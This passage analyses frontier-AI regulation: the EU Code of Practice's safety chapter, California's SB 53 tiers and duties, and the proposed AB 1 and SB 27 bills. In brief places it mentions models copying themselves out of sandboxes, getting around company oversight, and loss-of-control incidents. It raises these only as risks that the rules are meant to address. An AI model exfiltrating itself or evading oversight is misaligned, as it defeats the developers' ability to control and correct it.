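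The company may proceed only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This applies to developing and using the model as well as selling it, so an unacceptable result could stop a training run. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to restrict or withdraw it. In either case, the company then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the beginning.

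### Safeguards and security

The chapter lists possible safeguards without requiring any particular one. The company could remove dangerous material from the training data, filter what the model receives and produces, train it to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users at first. The safeguards it chooses must withstand attempts to get around them, given how the company releases the model. This is difficult for an open model, since anyone with the parameters can try to train the refusals away.

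The company must name the attackers its security is meant to keep out. These must include insiders and a hacking group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, and who start with no access to the company. The company has to plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if such a service is among the "other expected threat actors". A company with one of the world's best models will find it hard to deny that it should expect one.

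The security measures include a register of every device that stores the parameters, strong encryption, and background checks on staff who could access the parameters. The chapter also treats the model as a possible insider threat, so the company has to run it inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to make it harder for the model to copy itself out.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. A company can therefore reduce its competitors' obligations by releasing a more capable model for download.

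### The Model Report

By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. It can remove information only if national security law requires it to. In the report, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can judge for itself what a score means. The company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

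If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. For the example company, this would extend the 1 September deadline by about three weeks. The company must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding.

The company has to update the report whenever something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, such as an incident or a new tool that makes the model more powerful. If the company causes the change, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when it will release a better model within a month.

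The company publishes only summaries of its framework and Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out commercially sensitive details.

### External evaluators

The company must have independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to its own testing, unless it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The chapter's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

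The chapter gives little guidance on judging an evaluator's independence, beyond freedom from the company's money, management and control. The AI Office is developing a scoring system for this and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts generally liked it but asked for clearer criteria, including on financial independence.

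*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that a draft expected companies to give external evaluators "non-restrictive" access, engineering support and computing budgets on request. It argued that this went well beyond normal practice, and that outside research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) could provide part of the evaluation after release. The final chapter still requires the support and computing budgets, but only "adequate" access.

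After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, for example by suing them over what they publish, and it generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 deals with a problem familiar from banks and factories, where everyone assumes that somebody else is watching the risk. It divides the work into four responsibilities, and a company that assigns them as follows will normally satisfy the measure:

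- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or to an independent body.
- *Ownership* belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products.
- *Assurance*, meaning checks on whether the whole arrangement works, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

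The separation between the second and third roles matters most in practice. If the head of research were also the chief risk officer, the person who wants to release the model on a given date would also be checking whether that date is too early.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

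In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal study of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It focuses on the four responsibilities, on the grounds that companies most need clarification there. It interprets them by their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. Its recommendations are priorities for implementing each part of the commitment and a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

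### Reporting incidents

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines for doing so. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved in the incident.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
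| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company has to report harm if it has a reasonably likely suspicion that its model caused it, even without proof. Suppose a criminal uses the company's model to break into a hospital network, and a patient dies. If the hospital recovers its systems, the disruption is arguably not "irreversible", so the two-day deadline may not apply. The company would still have five days to report the breach and ten to report the death.

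The first report covers what happened, who suffered, how the model was involved and what the company has done about it. An analysis of the underlying cause can follow. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. It doesn't have to report near misses individually, but it must consider them in its risk assessments.

### What signing gains, and what non-signers must show

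Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. The Code's own objectives, in the version on the Future of Life Institute website, state that even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, which are technical standards written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, although CSET uses the phrase to describe the benefit of signing the Code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also distinguishes the Code from harmonised standards, and notes that the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU.

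Signing the Code lets a provider demonstrate compliance by showing that it follows the Code. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories do so, under its 2025 guidelines. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Its fourth meeting, in July 2026, dealt with systemic risk and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

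A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough. The guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, and warn that non-signers may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore also influences what non-signers do, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from a British research centre, confirms that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of their methods. For example, a non-signer isn't bound by the Code's two-day deadline, but if it took three weeks to report a disabled power grid, it would have trouble arguing that this was "without undue delay".

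The AI Office took this approach in its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, such as Almawave and Pleias, and the Act allows providers without a systemic-risk model to commit only to the parts on Article 53. The list therefore doesn't show which companies have systemic-risk models.

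Some signatories have explained publicly how they apply the Code. OpenAI did so at the end of July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. When it announced this in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach.

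Meta has not signed any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories, though that doesn't necessarily mean they have refused to sign.

Unlike Meta, xAI accepted the safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, even though it is by far the longest of the three. xAI objected mainly to rules that apply to every provider.

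### Models from before August 2025

A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chapter's drafters gave in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models. Such models will be at least two years old by then, and providers may withdraw some instead of writing the documentation.

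Some of these older models can also serve as reference models under the Code. A company can skip parts of the process, including external evaluation, for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

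A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself. Models on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 are exempt from that condition, as long as there is no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore release a small, cheap model in 2027 without external evaluation because it is no more capable than a 2025 model that never had a full assessment under the Code. This is a sensible way to save effort if the 2025 model was safe, and two years of public use are some evidence that it was.

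### The burden on European companies

Companies have complained for years that the EU's digital rules are too burdensome. When the Code came out, IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* connected it with that criticism. (IAPP is a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance.) Kaplan argued more specifically that the Code would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and so hold back the European companies that want to build on them.

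One reply is that the systemic-risk duties apply to very few companies. The chapter's drafters assumed 5 to 15, and most of the European signatories are unlikely to be among them. The Code also lets small and medium-sized companies write a less detailed Model Report, put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

Another reply is that the leading companies were already doing most of what the chapter requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with the companies' published documents and found similar commitments or practices at five or more companies for most of the measures.

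That is a good answer to a large American developer but a weaker one to a European start-up. OpenAI already has safety teams and relationships with outside evaluators, whereas a company that crosses 10^25 FLOP for the first time may have to build both from nothing. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. If the Commission leaves it unchanged, more of the providers of such models will be small.

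Some researchers have the opposite worry, that the rules suit the largest companies too well. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports the argument that the EU's dependence on these companies' expertise and infrastructure makes them "co-stewards" of regulation and could increase their influence over how it works. Both criticisms can be true, because fixed compliance costs hurt small companies more than large ones.

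### Providers set their own limits

The more serious criticism is that the Code lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. The example company chose its own tiers for biological weapons, its own tests and its own safety margin. A rival could set its tiers higher, run easier tests and reach the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

GovAI finds this problem in evaluations of biological risk, where companies have perhaps the most experience. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their evaluations. The evaluations also focus on the version of a model for ordinary customers and cover "trusted access" programmes, in which selected users may get a model with fewer restrictions, less consistently.

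Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that decisions such as how to define "safe" and when to stop testing matter as much as the test results, but that providers don't have to disclose them as decisions. The point about disclosure is only partly true of signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria in the framework, explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. The public sees summaries at most.

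In the Code's defence, the Commission doesn't have to accept a provider's judgement. It receives the provider's reasoning and evidence, often with an outside evaluator's report. Because following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, the Commission can find that a signatory's limits are too lenient to satisfy Article 55. The Code also requires frameworks to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers. A company that falls well behind its competitors is therefore in breach, but if all the providers are too lenient, the benchmark will be too low.

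A single numerical limit for all providers, like the limits lawmakers set for pollution, would be hard to apply because many companies can only describe the risk of, say, an engineered pandemic as "moderate" or "low", and nobody can check those words against a number. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without dictating them, and GovAI makes nine recommendations for making assessments of biological risk more comparable. Providers would still set their own limits under either proposal, but lenient limits would be easier to spot.

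## How California sorts frontier developers and what each tier must do

California's Legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and any version of such a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Companies would have had to test these models to make sure they didn't harm people, Myrow reported in the NPR story *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* in August 2024, when the bill passed.

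SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an independent auditor every year. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because of which models it covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

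Newsom then convened a group of academics to advise on what to do instead. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Among measures based on the cost of building a model, the group considered training compute the most attractive, but thought it best combined with other measures. They were sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a developer, such as its size. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, which is a general feature of a developer, but uses revenue only to divide companies that have already met the compute test.

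Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he drew on the group's recommendations to expand it into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies, according to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The Legislature then narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a large developer. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied them.

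Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, even though both bills used the same compute threshold. He probably accepted it the second time because SB 53 imposes lighter duties. A harmless company that SB 53 covers by mistake has to publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped it from releasing its model. The lighter duties make the crude threshold easier to defend, but SB 53 still doesn't cover the small, dangerous models that Newsom worried about.

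### The compute test

The compute test comes first. A company with no finished or planned model above 10^26 operations is outside the law, whatever its revenue. The revenue test only determines whether a frontier developer is also a large one.

California has no procedure for designating a company as covered or for a company to rebut that status. A company that thinks the law doesn't cover it therefore doesn't comply, and the disagreement becomes known only if somebody sues. The company would then have to explain its operation count to a judge.

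The compute test applies to each model separately. A company that trains five models with 4 × 10^25 operations each has used 2 × 10^26 in total, but none of the five is a frontier model, so the company isn't a frontier developer.

A company's plans for a training run count, as well as the computing it has already done. Suppose a company starts a run on 1 February and plans to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a frontier developer that day. Two months later, after using 6 × 10^25 operations, it abandons the run because the results are disappointing. It probably stops being a frontier developer then, because it has not used 10^26 operations and no longer intends to, but the statute doesn't mention abandoned runs.

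The company's duties during those two months are also unclear. AGORA's copy of the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this model had not reached that number. If it had caused a serious accident in March, the company could have argued that it had no duty to report the accident, because the duty covers only frontier models. But the statute also refers to a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes little sense if a model becomes a frontier model only at the end of training. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, so they would probably reject the company's argument.

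A company can also raise its target during training. If it intends to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations but likes the results and decides in May to continue to 1.2 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer in May. An investigator would need internal plans or computer reservations to establish the date, because an operation count doesn't show what the company intended.

A company that has completed a frontier model remains a frontier developer permanently, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one, with no time limit. A company that trained a frontier model in 2026 and then switched to small models would still qualify in 2035. It would have little to do, though, because most of the duties concern new frontier models or ones it still has.

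### The revenue test

SB 53 counts gross revenue from any business anywhere in the world. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained one frontier model, even if it had never sold an AI product.

Investment does not count as revenue, so a company that had raised $3 billion and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but sold nothing yet, would be in the lower tier. SB 1047's test would have included what the company spent on the model. The Legislature told the Department of Technology to keep the upper tier focused on "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of resources for companies that rely on investors' money.

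#### Investors and affiliates

The revenue of a company's affiliates also counts. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. If one person controls both an AI start-up and a car manufacturer, the manufacturer's revenue counts toward the start-up's total.

The statute doesn't define "control", which makes it hard to classify a developer with a large minority investor. Suppose a cloud company with $200 billion in revenue owns 30% of a start-up with $60 million in revenue, holds one of its seven board seats, and supplies all of its computing power under a long-term contract. The start-up is far below the revenue threshold for the upper tier unless the cloud company controls it, in which case their combined revenue puts it in that tier.

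A court might borrow a definition from another law. US securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, contracts or other means. California's consumer privacy law counts majority ownership, control over the election of most directors, and the power to exercise a "controlling influence" over management as control. The cloud company's shares and board seat don't give it control in the ordinary sense. Its contract gives it a great deal of leverage, because it could cut off the start-up's computers, but a supplier can have leverage without running its customer's business. The start-up therefore has the better argument, unless the contract also lets the cloud company veto important decisions such as the budget or the choice of chief executive.

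#### Crossing the line in the middle of a year

Suppose a frontier developer had revenue of $150 million in 2025. Its 2026 revenue passes $500 million in August and reaches $900 million by the end of December. It stays in the lower tier for all of 2026, because only the previous calendar year's revenue counts, and moves up on 1 January 2027.

The statute gives the company no grace period. If it releases a model on 20 December, it has to publish only basic facts about the model, but if it waits until 5 January, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and should already have published a framework for making them, so a sensible company would start writing the framework in August. If its revenue fell to $450 million in 2027, it would return to the lower tier on 1 January 2028.

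It is harder to say when an acquisition moves a developer into the higher tier. The statute applies to a developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had" the necessary revenue in the previous year. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys a small frontier developer in June, the more natural reading is that both companies' revenue from the previous year counts, so the developer moves into the higher tier on the day of the sale. But a lawyer could argue that the two companies had no collective revenue before they were affiliates, which would delay the change until January.

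### Duties by tier

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
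| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this information appears on an ordinary product page. A developer can include the report in a larger document, such as the "system card" that many AI companies already publish with a model.

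"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when giving it to outside testers mainly for evaluation. Selling early access to ten corporate customers counts as deployment. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't deploy it, so it doesn't have to publish this report.

The transparency report covers only frontier models, even when the company is a large frontier developer. If such a company releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 does not require a report for that model, even if 200 million people use it.

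A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If the office decides that a federal reporting standard is at least as strict as California's, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Breaking the federal standard then becomes a violation of California's law.

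The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers more than formal documents. If an executive tells a journalist that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon when the company's tests show that it can, that could be a violation. The statute exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never publishes a transparency report is breaking the law but can't be fined under it. Whistleblowers at a developer of either size can still sue if it retaliates against them.

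### The framework

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside assessors, protection of unreleased parameters against theft, incident response, internal governance, and industry and national standards. Finally, it must cover the risk from internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight.

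The statute requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of these subjects, but it doesn't set a minimum. A company could describe its approach to outside assessors by saying it seldom uses them. The EU's Code of Practice requires independent evaluation before release, with a few exceptions.

Much of SB 53's force comes from requiring the developer to follow whatever it writes. Suppose Company A promises that outside experts will test every new model for four weeks, while Company B promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". If both allow three weeks of testing, only Company A has violated the law. A careful company that makes precise promises therefore takes more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Publication partly offsets this, because customers, journalists and lawmakers can compare the two documents and ask Company B what "appropriate" means.

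A company must review its framework at least once a year. It can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. Company A could decide on 1 March to reduce outside testing to one week, release a model on 10 March and publish the change on 30 March. Until then, the public would be relying on a promise that no longer applied. The transparency report might reveal the change sooner, since it must summarise the steps the company took to fulfil its framework.

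Large developers add four things to the transparency report: that summary, the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All four can be brief, and developers don't have to publish the full assessments.

Developers of either size may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years.

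### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may have the most advanced model in the world for months before anyone else can use it. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may follow another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing.

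The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know their contents, and Californians can't obtain them through a public records request. This confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding errors in the assessments.

The office receives only a summary, and SB 53 doesn't give it the power to demand the full assessment or inspect the model. If a developer writes that its internal model poses little risk, the office can ask questions, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to answer. The Attorney General has wider investigative powers under other California laws.

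### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer can't punish them for disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. It also can't use a contract to prevent these disclosures. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that what they disclose is true.

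A covered employee who sues for retaliation must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

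The main criticism is that few people qualify. A member of the safety team is clearly covered. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster probably isn't, even if they are the first to notice a model copying its own parameters to an outside server. Contractors don't seem to be covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models. SB 1047 would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

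Employees outside the definition can still rely on Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. This helps if the company has broken its framework or hidden an incident. It is less useful to a product engineer who believes a release is dangerous but legal, because they have no violation to report. SB 53 would protect a covered employee who disclosed the same danger.

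Covered employees can make protected disclosures only to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or fix the problem. This excludes journalists and, surprisingly, the Office of Emergency Services, even though it receives the incident reports and the summaries about internal models. An employee who knew that one of those summaries was false would be safer reporting it to the Attorney General.

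SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more models than its other provisions. They define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold, while the other provisions refer to frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from a smaller model, or from one still in training, without first working out whether its training has used more than 10^26 operations.

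Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a danger or violation. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for reports in which they are accused. In a safety team of six people, though, colleagues may soon work out who made an anonymous report about a particular test.

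### The yearly review of the definitions

The Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions each year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. Under the statute's aims for that review, "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources.

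The second aim differs from the current rule. As training gets cheaper, a company several years behind the leaders will be able to train a model with 10^26 operations and so count as a frontier developer under the present definition. The department could recommend a higher compute threshold or an additional capability test.

The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. It must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress defined frontier models by their performance on hacking tests, the department would have to consider whether California should do the same, and weigh that against SB 53's preference for simple criteria that a company can apply before training begins.

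Only the Legislature can act on the recommendations, because the definitions are part of the statute and SB 53 doesn't authorise any agency to change them by regulation. A recommendation made in January 2027 might lead to a bill passed that September, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The Legislature accepted this delay when it removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. Companies benefit because no official can suddenly bring them under the law or move them up a tier. The Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, favours a law with limited reach, but argues that SB 53's value depends on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date as more capable companies enter the market.

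### The Carnegie study

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Ziosi et al. see the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later laws by making companies disclose how they manage risk.

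The report treats as open several questions that the statute seems to settle, including which companies should be covered, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should prioritize incident reports. According to the report, California's early choices on these questions are likely to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. That seems right, particularly for the frameworks, because if the first ones are vague and the state doesn't object, later companies will copy them.

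According to the report, California also needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The report describes this as AI fully automating AI research and development, possibly leading to an "intelligence explosion". SB 53 requires large developers to consider risks from internal use, but has no specific rule for a model that does its developer's research.

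The report describes the approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims about risk, which is probably too generous. SB 53 requires no outside tests. It provides for confidential summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers, all of which depend on someone inside the company choosing to tell the truth.

The writers are well informed but not entirely detached. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, contributed while at Carnegie and now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which must make many of the choices the report discusses.

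### AB 1: a proposal to tighten SB 53

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced several bills on frontier AI. None of them is law, and their contents may change.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would revise SB 53. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports, and that it is unclear whether SB 53 required them to report any of those incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supports the bill, says in *RTFB* (2026) that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

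| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Risk assessment | According to a large developer's own framework | Required before internal use and before release |
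| Outside evaluators at large developers | As the developer chooses | Assigned by the state and embedded in the company |
| Emergency orders | No such power | The Office of Emergency Services could issue them |

The new spending test would move many companies up a tier. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% utilisation would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, one such training run would cost $140 million. Almost any company that does such a run within a year would therefore exceed AB 1's $100 million threshold, including the research company with $3 billion from investors and no sales. That research company would have the heaviest duties under AB 1, whereas SB 53 leaves it in the lower tier.

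AB 1's lower compute threshold would create a new lower tier. At the same price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A company could do one or two of these a year and still spend well under $100 million on frontier research. SB 53 does not cover such a company, but AB 1 would give it the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

This change also conflicts with the aim SB 53 sets for the Department of Technology. If the threshold is meant to follow the frontier, it should rise as the leading models use more compute, but AB 1 would cut it by a factor of ten. Supporters of AB 1 could cite the Legislature's finding in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and require further legislation. The choice between the two thresholds depends on whether the law should cover only the leading models or any model above a certain level of danger.

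Embedded evaluators would be the largest change to the duties. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in 2025, and AB 1 would introduce a stronger one, because embedded auditors can watch a company make decisions instead of reviewing what it has prepared for an annual visit. The state would choose the evaluators, which would remove one obvious conflict of interest, but it would have to find enough people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them.

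Under its emergency powers, the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about it. AB 1 would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

### SB 27: a proposal to control the pace

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go much further by requiring companies to report monthly on how they divide their computing power between safety research and advancing their technology. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists computing power used to serve customers as a third category in the reports.

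The bill would also limit the share of computing power that the largest companies can devote to recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter. The office could also delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, or require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to reduce risk. According to Data Governance Signal, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

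A list of the five fastest companies would be a new kind of classification for California. Under SB 53, a developer can work out its tier from its own records. To know whether it was among the top five, it would need to know how quickly its competitors were progressing, which they have good reason to keep secret. A company could also enter or leave the group because a competitor slowed down or sped up.

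Another weakness of limiting the share of computing power used for self-improvement is that the permitted amount grows with the company. Under a 20% limit, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for self-improvement, and if it bought another million, it could use 400,000. The rule would slow a company down at any given size, but it wouldn't stop the company from using more chips for self-improvement as it grew. A limit on the absolute amount would, and the office's power to set compute limits might extend to that. Either kind of limit would require evaluators to decide what each computation was for, which is difficult when the same coding agent both serves customers and writes training software.

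Mowshowitz also supports SB 27, though he says that a year earlier he would have been too worried about clumsy or excessive use of its powers to do so. He now thinks the risk is worth taking because AI could begin improving itself within a year. He expects critics to say that the bills favour the leading companies, and replies that the serious restrictions apply only to those companies. Some of their employees have welcomed the bills, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who supports both, and a colleague known as Roon, who likes AB 1 but has doubts about SB 27's limits on shares of computing power.

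Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would enforce both bills, is backing them. Another bill introduced that day, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. The session's main work begins on 4 January 2027, three days after the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due. Any bill that passes will go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra instead of Newsom.

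## The same developer under different laws: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

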